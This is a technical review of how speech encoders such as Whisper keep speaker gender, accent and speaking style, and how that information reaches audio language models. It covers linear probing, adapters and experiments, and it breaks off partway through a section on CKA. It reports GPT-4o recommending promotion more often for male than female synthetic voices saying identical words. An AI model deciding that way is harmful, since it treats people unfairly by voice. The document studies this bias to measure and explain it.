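# Speaker Information in Speech Encoders and Its Effect on Language Model Decisions

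## How a spoken request reaches a language model

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording of speech into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. An audio language model takes these vectors as input and answers a spoken request without first transcribing it. Researchers also call these systems SpeechLLMs, spoken language models or large audio language models (LALMs). Because the model works from sound, it receives tone, emphasis and background noise along with the words, as well as cues to the speaker's gender, accent and age. Researchers have begun to ask whether the cues about the speaker change the model's answers and decisions when the words stay the same.

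In the older design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and the language model receives only the text. Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's first voice mode are examples (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models Should Take into Account…*). Cascades are slow because each stage waits for the one before it. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024, *LLaMA-Omni*) built the audio language model LLaMA-Omni partly to avoid this delay, and it can respond in as little as 236 milliseconds.

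When someone takes two seconds to ask, "Should I ask my manager for a raise?", the language model in a cascade receives eight words and a question mark. If the transcript is right, a man from Texas and a woman from London give the model identical input. According to He and colleagues, a cascade therefore removes the source of variation between voices. That holds for a correct transcript, but recognisers make more mistakes for some groups. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of over 400 studies, cite higher word error rates for speakers of African American English, among others. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A transcript also preserves dialect (differences in vocabulary and grammar), but it drops accent (how a speaker pronounces the same words).

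### Inside the encoder

Many audio language models process speech using part of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists LLaMA-Omni, Mini-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio among them. Whisper's encoder turns sound into vectors, and its decoder turns those vectors into a transcript. These models keep the encoder and replace the decoder with a language model.

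The encoder receives a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, rather than the raw waveform. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how software produces this grid. The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second. It then moves a 25-millisecond window along the sound in 10-millisecond steps, measuring the energy in each of 80 frequency bands at each step. The bands follow the Mel scale, which approximates human judgements of pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Taking logarithms of the energies compresses the range between loud and quiet. The later version large-v3, which most of the models below use, has 128 bands.

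Two convolutions come next. A convolution slides a small set of learned weights along the grid and combines neighbouring columns, three at a time in Whisper. The second advances two columns per step, which halves the sequence's length. The encoder then adds a signal that marks each position in time and passes the sequence through a stack of Transformer blocks. Each block first updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others (self-attention), then transforms each vector separately with a small feed-forward network. Large-v3 has 32 blocks and vectors of 1,280 numbers, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026).

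Whisper always processes 30 seconds of audio and pads anything shorter. Those 30 seconds become 3,000 spectrogram columns and, after the halving, 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. The smaller versions of Whisper also produce 1,500 vectors, but each holds fewer numbers. *WhiSQA* (Close, Hong et al., 2025) uses Whisper-small, whose vectors hold 768 numbers.

Each vector draws on more than its own 20 milliseconds of sound. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the span as about 65 milliseconds after the convolutions, and self-attention then mixes in sound from further away. Neighbouring vectors therefore overlap a good deal. When Cho and colleagues dropped every second vector from the output of Whisper's largest version, its WER on LibriTTS, a collection of clean read speech, went from 4.31 to 4.30 percent. Transcription evidently does not need the whole output,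 which leaves capacity for other information, though this result does not show what that information is.

The information in the encoder's output depends on how the encoder was trained. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. These figures are for the 2022 models, not the later large-v3. Whisper was trained to predict the text, which doesn't generally require the encoder to record who is speaking, or require it to discard that information.

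The data did favour speaker information in one respect, because many transcripts included the speaker's name. Early Whisper models inserted plausible but usually wrong names into their output, until Radford and colleagues retrained them briefly on transcripts without names. Information about accent is more likely to be useful, since a network that has to recognise one word in many pronunciations may do better if it also represents the speaker's accent. Whatever the reason, the encoder's layers do retain speaker identity. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Whisper-SV* when they used those layers to verify speakers.

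### From the adapter into the prompt

A language model also works on vectors. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table and runs the sequence through its layers. The encoder's vectors have the wrong width for this sequence, and there are too many of them. A small network called an adapter, or projector, changes their width and reduces their number.

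Fang and colleagues give the adapter of LLaMA-Omni in two lines. Write the encoder's output as h₁, h₂, …, h_N. The adapter first joins every k consecutive vectors end to end:

h′ᵢ = [h₍ₖ₍ᵢ₋₁₎₊₁₎ ⊕ … ⊕ h₍ₖᵢ₎]

It then passes the joined vectors H′ through two layers of learned weights, with a step between them (ReLU) that sets negative numbers to zero:

S = Linear(ReLU(Linear(H′)))

Joining vectors end to end preserves all the information they contain about the speaker's voice. The two linear layers can discard some of that information, but only if training adjusts their weights to do so.

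Voxtral, a pair of open models from the French company Mistral, uses an encoder based on Whisper large-v3 and an adapter that shortens the encoder's output sequence by a factor of four.

| Stage in Voxtral | Rate per second | Padded 30 seconds | The two-second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 samples | 480,000 samples | 32,000 |
| Log-Mel spectrogram | 100 columns | 3,000 columns of 128 values | 200 |
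| Encoder output | 50 vectors | 1,500 vectors of 1,280 values | 100 |
| Adapter output | 12.5 vectors | 375 vectors | 25 |

The smaller model, Voxtral Mini, has 640 million parameters in the encoder, 25 million in the adapter and 3.6 billion in the language model. Without the shortening, half an hour of sound at 50 vectors per second would take up 90,000 positions, nearly three times what the language model can hold. Mistral's researchers tried several rates in *Voxtral* (2025). The model answered spoken questions slightly better at 12.5 vectors per second than at 50, but its French transcription got worse at 6.25. They suspect that 12.5 works well because each audio vector then holds about as much information as one text token.

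The adapter's output goes straight into the prompt. In LLaMA-Omni, the speech vectors fill a placeholder in the prompt template, surrounded by the vectors of the template's text. The language model then processes the whole prompt as one sequence, and every word of its answer can draw on any position in that sequence.

For a study of voices, the important difference is that a spoken word's vectors are computed from the recording, while a typed word's vector comes from the table. The typed word "raise" gets the same vector no matter who typed it. When the word is spoken, its vectors differ between two speakers, or between two attempts by one speaker.

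Some recent models still use Whisper's design. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (July 2026) uses a fine-tuned encoder with the large-v3 architecture, and *Au-M-ol* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses the older large-v2. Other developers no longer use it. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an encoder trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio paired with machine-made transcripts. This encoder produces one vector per 160 milliseconds of audio.

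Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, of October 2026, replaces continuous vectors with discrete codes. Every 40 milliseconds of sound becomes a group of 20 codes, each describing what the previous ones did not capture, and four groups form one input vector for the language model. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the network that produces the codes learned from music and other sounds as well as speech, so the codes have to describe more than words.

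### Gender and accent in the sound

The vocal folds open and close many times a second, at a rate called the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners perceive as pitch. Men's speaking voices tend to average between 100 and 130 hertz and women's between 180 and 220, mainly because men's vocal folds are on average longer and thicker. The throat and mouth then amplify some frequencies more than others, producing resonances called formants. Men's vocal tracts are also longer on average, which lowers their formants. A system could also infer personal attributes such as gender from intensity, speech rate and prosody (the melody and stress of speech), according to He and colleagues.

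Formants also distinguish one vowel from another, so the measurements that separate "ask" from "hook" carry information about the size of the speaker's vocal tract. This is one example of what Lin and colleagues mean when they describe words, identity and accent as fused in the signal. An editor can't remove the speaker information from a recording by deleting a single piece, as they could delete "she" from a written sentence.

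Accents differ mostly in rhythm and in how vowels and consonants sound. Our Texan says "ask" with roughly the vowel of "cat" and pronounces the *r* at the end of "manager". A Londoner is more likely to use the vowel of "father" and drop the *r*. Many speakers of Indian or Singaporean English give their syllables more even lengths than the Texan or the Londoner.

These are all group tendencies. Some women have lower voices than some men, and F0 shifts with age, mood, language and listener. A speaker from Leeds may use a short vowel in "ask" much like the American one. A model that responds to high F0 will therefore treat some men as it treats most women, and an experiment that compares only one man with one woman cannot separate the effect of gender from that of their other differences.

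Perceived gender is the gender that listeners or classifiers attribute to a voice, and it can differ from the gender the speaker identifies with. A classifier may label a trans woman's voice male, and it has no good label for many non-binary speakers. Much of the research uses synthetic voices, so there is no speaker to ask. For *VoiceBBQ*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) generated test speech with a synthesis program, using four voices for each combination of gender (male or female) and accent (American or British). A gender classifier agreed with the intended label for 96.5 percent of the recordings, and an accent classifier for 94.8 percent. The voices therefore sound as intended to a machine, and results obtained with them are about perceived gender.

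### Frozen and further-trained encoders

Developers who attach a pretrained encoder to a language model can freeze the encoder's weights or keep training them. Fang and colleagues kept Whisper large-v3 frozen throughout LLaMA-Omni's training, so the adapter receives whatever OpenAI's training left in the encoder's output. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) started from the same Whisper weights but continued training the encoder together with the language model. Qwen2-Audio also averages neighbouring vectors in a pooling layer, which leaves one vector per 40 milliseconds of audio. Findings about the original Whisper therefore apply directly to LLaMA-Omni's encoder but are at best a guide to Qwen2-Audio's.

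Many developers mix the two approaches. Mistral froze the encoder and the language model for Voxtral's first pass over the data and trained only the adapter. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team first froze the language model while training the adapters and then the encoders, and afterwards trained everything together.

A model's design alone does not determine whether further training strengthens or weakens speaker information, although Choi and colleagues attribute a difference between LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio to design. Chu and colleagues built Qwen2-Audio to analyse sounds as well as to chat, and tested it on recognising speakers' emotions, a task that rewards attention to the voice. Other kinds of training discourage that attention. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3.5-Omni to answer a spoken question the way it answers the same question in writing, where there is no voice. Mistral scored Voxtral's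 answers with a reward model that received only a transcript, so an answer earned no credit for suiting the speaker's voice. Both teams were trying to improve answers, and neither method tested whether the voice still affected them.

### The claim in five premises

An experiment by He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on recordings of 43 synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker". They asked the model whether each speaker should get a promotion. It recommended one for 13 of the 20 male voices (65 percent) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8 percent). The sample was small, and some variations of the test showed weaker differences or none.

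Choi and colleagues explain such effects by suggesting that the encoder "may not fully abstract away speaker-specific attributes" before its output reaches the language model. Concluding from this that speech encoders make language models treat speakers unfairly requires five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The encoder keeps speaker attributes.** Its output must contain residual speaker information, meaning whatever one can still learn about the speaker beyond the words.

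2. **The attributes reach the language model.** The adapter, pooling or further training could remove them on the way. Outsiders can check this only in models whose weights are open, which excludes GPT-4o.

3. **The model's outputs depend on them with the words fixed.** Information can sit in a model's input without affecting any answer. The test is to play matched recordings, which have the same words in different voices, and measure the voice effect, the change in output when only the voice changes.

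4. **Misrecognised words or faulty recordings do not explain the dependence.** A model that mistakes "raise" for "race" in one accent will answer differently for a reason that has little to do with its view of the speaker. Recording quality is a rival explanation too. Close and colleagues predicted listeners' quality ratings from Whisper's encoder output with an average correlation of about 0.92, so that output registers a bad recording as well as a voice. And quality can go along with gender: Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone compression degrades female speech more than male speech.

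5. **The dependence is unjustified.** Sometimes the voice is a proper reason for a different answer, as when a language learner asks for comments on an accent. In a decision about promoting a construction worker, it is hard to think of one.

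## What speech encoders keep about the speaker

To test whether a speech encoder keeps information about the speaker, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the speaker's gender or accent from the encoder's vectors. The encoder stays frozen during training, so a probe that succeeds must be using information already in those vectors.

### How a linear probe works

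Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, averaged the encoder's vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_F over time to get one vector per recording:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_F) / F

For an attribute with two labels, the probe multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. This is logistic regression:

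z = w · h̄ + b

p(female) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The researcher then counts how often the probe is right on recordings left out of training.

Suppose an encoder's vectors hold two numbers instead of 1,280, and two people each say the same short word, which the encoder represents with three vectors. Training produced the weights w = (4, −2) and the constant b = −0.4.

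| | Three vectors | Average | z | p(female) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First speaker | (0.2, 1.0), (0.6, 0.4), (1.0, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.5) | 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Second speaker | (0.0, 1.1), (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | 4 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2 | 0.23 |

The probe labels the first voice female and the second male. To classify among several accents, it learns one set of weights per accent and picks the accent with the highest score.

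Researchers use a linear probe because a large network could learn to infer gender from almost any detailed record of the sound, including the raw spectrogram, so its success would reveal little about the encoder. A linear probe succeeds only if a weighted sum of the values in the encoder's vectors can pick out the attribute. In a model like LLaMA-Omni, the adapter, which is the next network after the encoder, also begins with a weighted sum.

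### Why training on transcripts leaves the speaker in

Training adjusts Whisper to minimise a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability. For a recording x with transcript tokens y₁, …, y_T, and with E(x) for the encoder's output, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, E(x))

This formula does not include the speaker's gender. If two encoders lead to exactly the same word probabilities, their losses are equal even if the output of one also reveals the speaker's gender, so training does not favor the one that hides it. To remove gender, a developer would have to add a term to the loss that rises when gender can be read from the output, or make the output so small that only the words fit. Whisper's output is large. For 30 seconds of audio, in which few people speak more than a hundred words, large-v3 produces 1.92 million numbers.

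Information about the speaker may also help an encoder recognize words. The same formants can produce one vowel when the speaker is a tall man and another when the speaker is a child, so a network that has estimated vocal tract length can tell the vowels apart more easily. Information about accent can help in the same way, since a Londoner's vowel in "ask" is close to the one many Americans use in "hot".

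Training an encoder for transcription can also reduce speaker information, since the decoder's task is easier if every pronunciation of a word produces similar vectors. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured this effect in wav2vec2, an encoder first trained to fill in hidden stretches of unlabelled speech. After that first stage, a probe identified the speaker from the last layer with 94.5 percent accuracy, averaged over speakers. In a version further trained on transcription, the probe's accuracy fell towards the later layers instead of rising, but it stayed above the guessing baseline in every layer. Transcription training seems to reduce speaker information, but it doesn't remove all of it.

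Whisper's transcription hardly depends on the direction that a linear gender probe reads. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) took 779 recordings of men and added a fixed vector to the states inside Whisper-medium's encoder to push them towards "female". The share of recordings that a probe on the next layer labelled female rose from 5.5 to 99.9 percent, while the word error rate fell from 12.8 percent by about 0.24 percentage points. This fits the idea that the encoder keeps gender information mostly without using it to recognise words, although it could still be using the speaker's voice in some form that a linear probe misses.

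### Gender and accent, layer by layer

Glazer and colleagues trained a gender probe on each layer of Whisper large-v3, using 2,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and tested it on 500 others. On the vectors that enter the first Transformer block, the probe was 55.5 percent accurate, little better than chance. By layer 25 of 32, its accuracy reached 94.6 percent. The blocks' only source of information about the speaker is the recording, so they must have rearranged information that was already there into a form that lets a weighted sum predict gender.

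Glazer and colleagues also asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's gender, and it was right 87.8 percent of the time. They conclude that the model has more information than its answers show. They may be right, but the comparison is loose because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples, while Qwen2-Audio was only asked a question. They also describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as a frozen copy of large-v3, but its developers report training it further, so the probe and Qwen2-Audio may not have used the same vectors.

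The accent experiment used recordings from New Zealand, the Welsh Valleys, South Africa and India, with 600 per group for training. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results. The main text reports 97.0 percent accuracy at layer 22 on 337 test recordings, while an appendix table gives 79.0 percent at layer 20 and 82.5 percent at layer 25. It would be odd for accuracy to rise 18 points in two layers and then fall nearly 15 in the next three. Each group's figures in the table are also even whole numbers, as if each group had 50 test recordings, so the table probably comes from a different test set. About 80 percent is the safer figure, and it is still far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing.

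*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) covers many more encoders: 17 Transformers, 12 of them versions of Whisper, and 7 Conformers, which add convolutions to each Transformer block. The study used more than 50,000 recordings from seven collections. For each attribute, it reports the peak position, which is the number of the layer with the best probe score divided by the total number of layers, so 0 is the start of the encoder and 1 is the end. In Whisper large-v3, gender peaked at 0.41, later than in any of the other 23 encoders, with 95.9 percent accuracy. Accent peaked at 0.71, later than in all but two, with 58.2 percent accuracy. Accent here means the speaker's first language, out of six (Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese), so guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time if the groups were equal in size.

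Late peaks are typical of Whisper. Averaged over its 12 versions, gender peaked at 0.34 and accent at 0.67, compared with 0.15 and 0.34 in the other Transformers. Roll and colleagues suspect that Whisper carries speaker cues deeper because OpenAI trained it on several tasks at once, including translation and language identification. But in their own data, gender and accent peak in almost the same places in the English-only versions, which weren't trained on those two tasks, as in the multilingual versions, which is evidence against this explanation.

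Bourrel and colleagues provide a third measurement, of Whisper-medium on Common Voice, a collection of recordings that volunteers make on their own devices. They report macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that weights each label equally.

| Study | Encoder | Gender: peak position and score | Accent: peak position and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 0.78 (layer 25 of 32), 94.6% | 0.69 (layer 22), 97.0% in the text; about 80% in the appendix |
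| Roll and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 0.41, 95.9% | 0.71, 58.2% (six first languages) |
| Bourrel and colleagues | Whisper-medium | 0.38 (layer 9 of 24), macro-F1 0.94 | 0.71 (layer 17), macro-F1 0.70 (five groups) |

The three studies define accent differently but find it at nearly the same encoder depth. Their results for gender differ, even between two studies of the same encoder.

One possible reason for the gap is that Glazer and colleagues averaged each recording's vectors, while Roll and colleagues trained their probes on single vectors, each covering a few hundredths of a second. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) points out that averaging can hide an attribute that is strong at some moments and weak at others, and instead uses a probe that learns which vectors to rely on. But Bourrel and colleagues also averaged, and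 even included the padding, which makes up 1,400 of the 1,500 vectors for a two-second recording. Their gender peak still came early, so averaging alone does not explain the gap unless Whisper-medium differs a good deal from large-v3.

The data may explain more of it. The 0.41 is an average of peak positions over several collections, so it could lie between an early peak in one and a late peak in another. Some of the collections did not identify the speakers. Roll and colleagues split those recordings at random, and they warn that this may have raised the scores of early layers.

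The most likely reason is that the gender curve is nearly flat over much of the encoder, in which case the exact position of the peak means little. With 500 test recordings, an accuracy of 94.6 percent has a standard error of about one point, so Glazer and colleagues could not have distinguished layer 25 from a layer that was half a point less accurate. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, found such a plateau in Gemma-4-12B. This Google model has no speech encoder and feeds 40-millisecond slices of sound directly into the language model. Its gender score was highest at layer 8 of 48, but every layer from 1 to 33 came within 5 percent of that score.

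For an audio language model, the encoder's last layer matters more than the peak, because the adapter usually takes its input from there. Fewer results are published for that layer. In the appendix to *Beyond Transcription*, accent accuracy is 78.5 percent at layer 31, the deepest layer listed, only four points lower than at layer 25. For gender, Glazer and colleagues give the accuracy only for layers 0 and 25, and Roll and colleagues report only the peak. The experiment with added vectors provides a result for the final state of Whisper-medium's encoder. When no vector was added, the probe labelled 5.1 percent of the men's recordings female and the rest correctly. Speaking style can also be recovered from the last layer. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a probe for seven styles reached about 83 percent accuracy on that layer of Whisper-large-v2.

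### Pitch detail fades, gender does not

Standard Whisper's encoder loses some information about pitch, the most obvious difference between men's and women's voices, so one might expect it to lose information about gender too. *Speaking Clearly* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing and rebuilding speech with Whisper's encoder, measured the loss of pitch. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear model to predict F0 (fundamental frequency, which we hear as pitch) from individual vectors. They used Mandarin recordings and only the moments when the vocal folds were vibrating. The correlation between predicted and actual F0 fell from 0.78 to 0.58, with the decline starting at layer 6. Squaring these values shows that the share of the variation in F0 captured by the predictions fell from about 61 to 34 percent.

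Part of the loss comes from Whisper's design. The correlation stayed near 0.76 in all layers when the researchers removed both the signal that marks each vector's position in time and the nonlinear step after each of the two opening convolutions. Their codec uses the 12-layer Whisper-small, so the figures for the 32 layers of large-v3 may differ.

Predicting pitch from one vector to the next is much harder than telling a man's voice from a woman's. Mandarin uses pitch changes within syllables to distinguish words, and the linear model had to track these changes. A gender probe only has to detect whether the voice's average pitch is nearer 115 hertz or 200. If each of a layer's F0 estimates were off by 40 hertz, and the errors were independent, the average of 50 estimates would be off by less than 6. Real errors are not independent, so averaging helps less. But the two pitches are 85 hertz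 apart, so the average can be much less accurate than this and still separate them. Formants, which the encoder needs to identify vowels, also help distinguish men's voices from women's.

Gemma-4-12B separates the two even more sharply, though in the layers of a language model. Rahul and colleagues found that a linear probe could explain 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of F0 at layer 4, but only 24 percent at layer 48, the last layer. The probe's accuracy in identifying the speaker among 462 people fell from 99.7 percent at layer 6 to 0.4 percent at layer 48, where guessing gives 0.2 percent. The score for gender was 0.998 at both layer 8 and layer 48. A network can thus lose nearly everything a linear probe could use to identify a person and still preserve gender, the attribute that matters most for discrimination.

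### What else a probe might be reading

A high score shows that some pattern in the vectors correlates with the label, but that pattern may not be the attribute the label names.

Suppose a dataset has four accent groups, each with ten speakers who made 60 recordings apiece, and a researcher splits the recordings at random. Nearly every test speaker then also appears in training, so the probe can do well by learning 40 voices instead of four accents. Putting all of a speaker's recordings in either the training set or the test set prevents this. Bourrel and colleagues did so for Common Voice, and Rahul and colleagues did so for everything except speaker identity, for which it is impossible. Glazer and colleagues do not report doing so for accents, which is another reason to be wary of the 97 percent. The best evidence on accent is therefore the macro-F1 of 0.70 in Whisper-medium, compared with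 0.19 for random guessing.

Gender is less exposed to this problem, since LibriSpeech's standard training and test sets share no speakers. But the 500 test recordings in *Beyond Transcription* come from a set with only 40 readers. Nearly all of the probe's 27 errors could be on recordings of two or three people with unusual voices, so a different 40 readers might give a noticeably different result.

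Recording conditions are harder to rule out. If speakers from one country tend to use cheaper microphones, a probe can score well on accent by detecting the microphone. *ACES* (2026), a study of accent in speech recognition, acknowledges this possibility for Common Voice but does not control for it. Whisper's encoder does retain information about recording conditions. Glazer and colleagues trained a probe to separate LibriSpeech's clean recordings from its more difficult ones, and it was right 90.0 percent of the time at layer 27.

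Class imbalance can also make a probe look better than it is. Rahul and colleagues used the TIMIT collection, in which about 70 percent of the speakers are men, so a probe that always predicts "male" is right about 70 percent of the time. Its macro-F1 is 0.41, because it scores zero on women. Rahul and colleagues also retrained every probe on randomly shuffled labels to check that it could not score well without a real pattern to find. The gender result of 0.998 is far above both baselines. The result for American dialect regions is much weaker, at 0.25, compared with 0.03 for always predicting the most common label.

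Some features of a voice also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a classifier is using. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) added measurements of prosody to an early Whisper layer, which appeared to improve a classifier by 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. A control that shifted the measurements in time, so that they no longer lined up with the speech, showed that only 0.001 of the gain came from prosody and the rest from speaker identity. A gender probe is ambiguous in the same way, because it may be responding to pitch, vocal-tract length or a habit of intonation.

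Some of these overlaps matter more than others for how language models treat speakers. If a model gives different advice to people with short vocal tracts, most women are affected, whether or not the model represents gender as a category. If it responds to cheap microphones, the problem has a different cause and needs a different fix. A probe cannot separate these cases, so an experiment on the model's answers is needed.

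### How much of the output concerns the speaker

A probe's accuracy also gives no idea of how large a part the speaker plays in the vectors. Shen and colleagues therefore turned the procedure around. Instead of predicting the speaker from the vectors, their "encoding probe" predicts the vectors from a list of known features: acoustic measurements such as pitch and formants, the speech sounds, the words, the grammar and the speaker's identity. They record the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the prediction misses. Then they leave out one kind of feature, fit the model again and see how much worse it gets:

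contribution of speaker = UV(all features except speaker) − UV(all features)

If the full list left 50 percent unexplained and the list without speaker labels left 52, the speaker's contribution would be two points.

In wav2vec2, speaker identity contributed less than acoustics or speech sounds at every layer, even though a probe could reliably identify the speaker. Training on transcription reduced the contribution of speaker identity further. It dominated only in a version that Shen and colleagues had trained to identify speakers, where the top layers contained almost nothing else. Transcription training had the same effect in larger versions of wav2vec2 and in HuBERT, a similar encoder, but the study does not include Whisper.

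One weakness of the method is that a kind of feature described by more numbers tends to explain more. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of the words from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57 percent of its earlier value. The method probably also understates the contribution of gender, because pitch and formants are counted as acoustic measurements and can still account for much of the difference between men and women after the speaker labels are removed.

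Speaker information that makes up a small part of an encoder's vectors can still have a large effect later, because the network that reads the vectors next can give a faint pattern a large weight. Whisper-SV, a speaker-verification system built on Whisper-large-v2, is an example. When Zhang and colleagues compared Whisper's vectors directly to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 44.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then trained a speaker-recognition network on the vectors from a single layer, and the rate fell to 2.9 percent. The same network had a rate of 4.4 percent when trained on ordinary spectral features instead. Whisper's encoder had made the speakers easier to tell apart, but only for a network trained to use its vectors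 for that task.

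## What reaches the language model and what it uses

A probe that detects gender or accent in the encoder's output establishes only the first of four properties, and each property needs its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The encoder's output contains the attribute | Train a linear probe on the encoder's vectors |
| The attribute arrives in the language model | Train the same kind of probe on the adapter's output and the language model's layers |
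| It affects the output | Change the voice, or the internal vectors that represent it, and compare the answers |
| The model can state it | Ask the model and score its reply |

Any of the last three can fail while the first holds. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) found that emotion information failed to reach the language model in Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. A probe for four emotions was 76 percent accurate on the encoder's last layer but only 54 percent accurate after the adapter. The probe reached 60 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

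In DeSTA2.5-Audio, which uses a frozen Whisper large-v3 encoder, information about intonation reached the language model but did not change its answers. Peng and Nuchged asked the model whether recorded sentences were questions or statements, using pairs with almost the same wording so that it had to rely on intonation. A probe on the adapter's output identified the sentence type correctly 76 percent of the time, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

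Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, give an example of the last failure. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch, and it was right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe on layer 2 of its language model was right 88.0 percent of the time, although the probe had the advantage of being given the start and end of each stretch.

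When a model correctly states an attribute of the speaker, its answer to that question depends on the voice, but its other answers may not. For example, a model may reliably name a speaker's gender and still give men and women the same career advice. Some models also respond differently to an accent they cannot name.

### Speaking style from the encoder to the answer

*Heard but Not Heeded*, published in September 2026, tracks speaking style through three audio language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B, a dialogue model that can clone voices. The study uses Expresso, a dataset in which speakers say the same sentences in different styles. The seven styles tested are confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The study did not test gender or accent, and its four speakers would have been too few for either.

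The researchers trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, then rotated the speakers. Guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time.

| Accuracy for seven styles | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Probe, after the adapter | 78.5% | 81.3% | no separate adapter |
| Probe, last layer measured | 78.7% | 73.6% | 59.5% |
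| Model's own description of the tone | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |

In Qwen2-Audio, one can predict from the adapter's design that the information will survive. The adapter is a single linear map, p = Wh + c, from encoder vectors of 1,280 numbers to vectors of 4,096. Suppose a probe with weights w reads an attribute from h. Unless W flattens some direction to zero, there are other weights v for which Wᵀv = w, and therefore

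v · p = w · h + v · c

The new probe's score differs from the old probe's only by a constant. This argument applies to gender and accent as well as to style, but it does not cover adapters with a nonlinear step, such as LLaMA-Omni's. The few points of accuracy missing after the adapter were probably lost in the encoder, because accuracy was highest at the 20th layer and the adapter reads the last.

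For the last row of the table, the researchers asked each model what the person was saying and in what tone, with a few example tones in the prompt. Software then sorted the replies by keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9 percent of whispered recordings, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 1.2 percent. None of the three models recognised more than 6 percent of the recordings in a confused tone.

The drop from about 80 percent to about 20 percent overstates how much of the available information the models fail to use. The probes again had the advantage of training on labelled examples, and the keyword list had no category for enunciated speech. Qwen2.5-Omni called some sad speech "sleepy", which was counted as an error even though the word reasonably describes slow, quiet speech.

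A second measurement avoids part of this problem by ignoring whether the description is right. It compares how closely the described tone follows the words with how closely it follows the style:

leakage = NMI(tone, words) / (NMI(tone, words) + NMI(tone, style))

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when each determines the other. The leakage ratio was 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles it was given, even the laughing one.

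The dataset has many sentences but only seven styles, which raises the ratio. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratios fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The order of the models didn't change, which *Heard but Not Heeded* treats as confirmation. But Chroma mostly follows the words in the first calculation and the style in the second, so only Qwen2-Audio's dependence on words appears in both.

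The researchers also tried to make style easier for the model to use. They retrained Qwen2-Audio's adapter to emphasise style and suppress content. A classifier attached to the adapter's output then identified the style 93.3 percent of the time, but the model's own accuracy fell from 19.7 to 18.0 percent. Making style easier for a classifier to detect did not help the model use it, though some of the failure may be because the language model had not been trained on the altered vectors.

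It is less clear why Qwen2.5-Omni does so much better. The researchers credit its training to produce speech as well as text, which rewards preserving style. That is plausible, but the two Qwen models also have different adapters and language models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of this training.

### How similar vectors can hide a readable attribute

*Heard but Not Heeded* also uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly a network arranges two sets of inputs. Let each row of a matrix X be the vector for one sentence in a normal voice, and the same row of Y the vector for that sentence whispered. After subtracting the average of each column,

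CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

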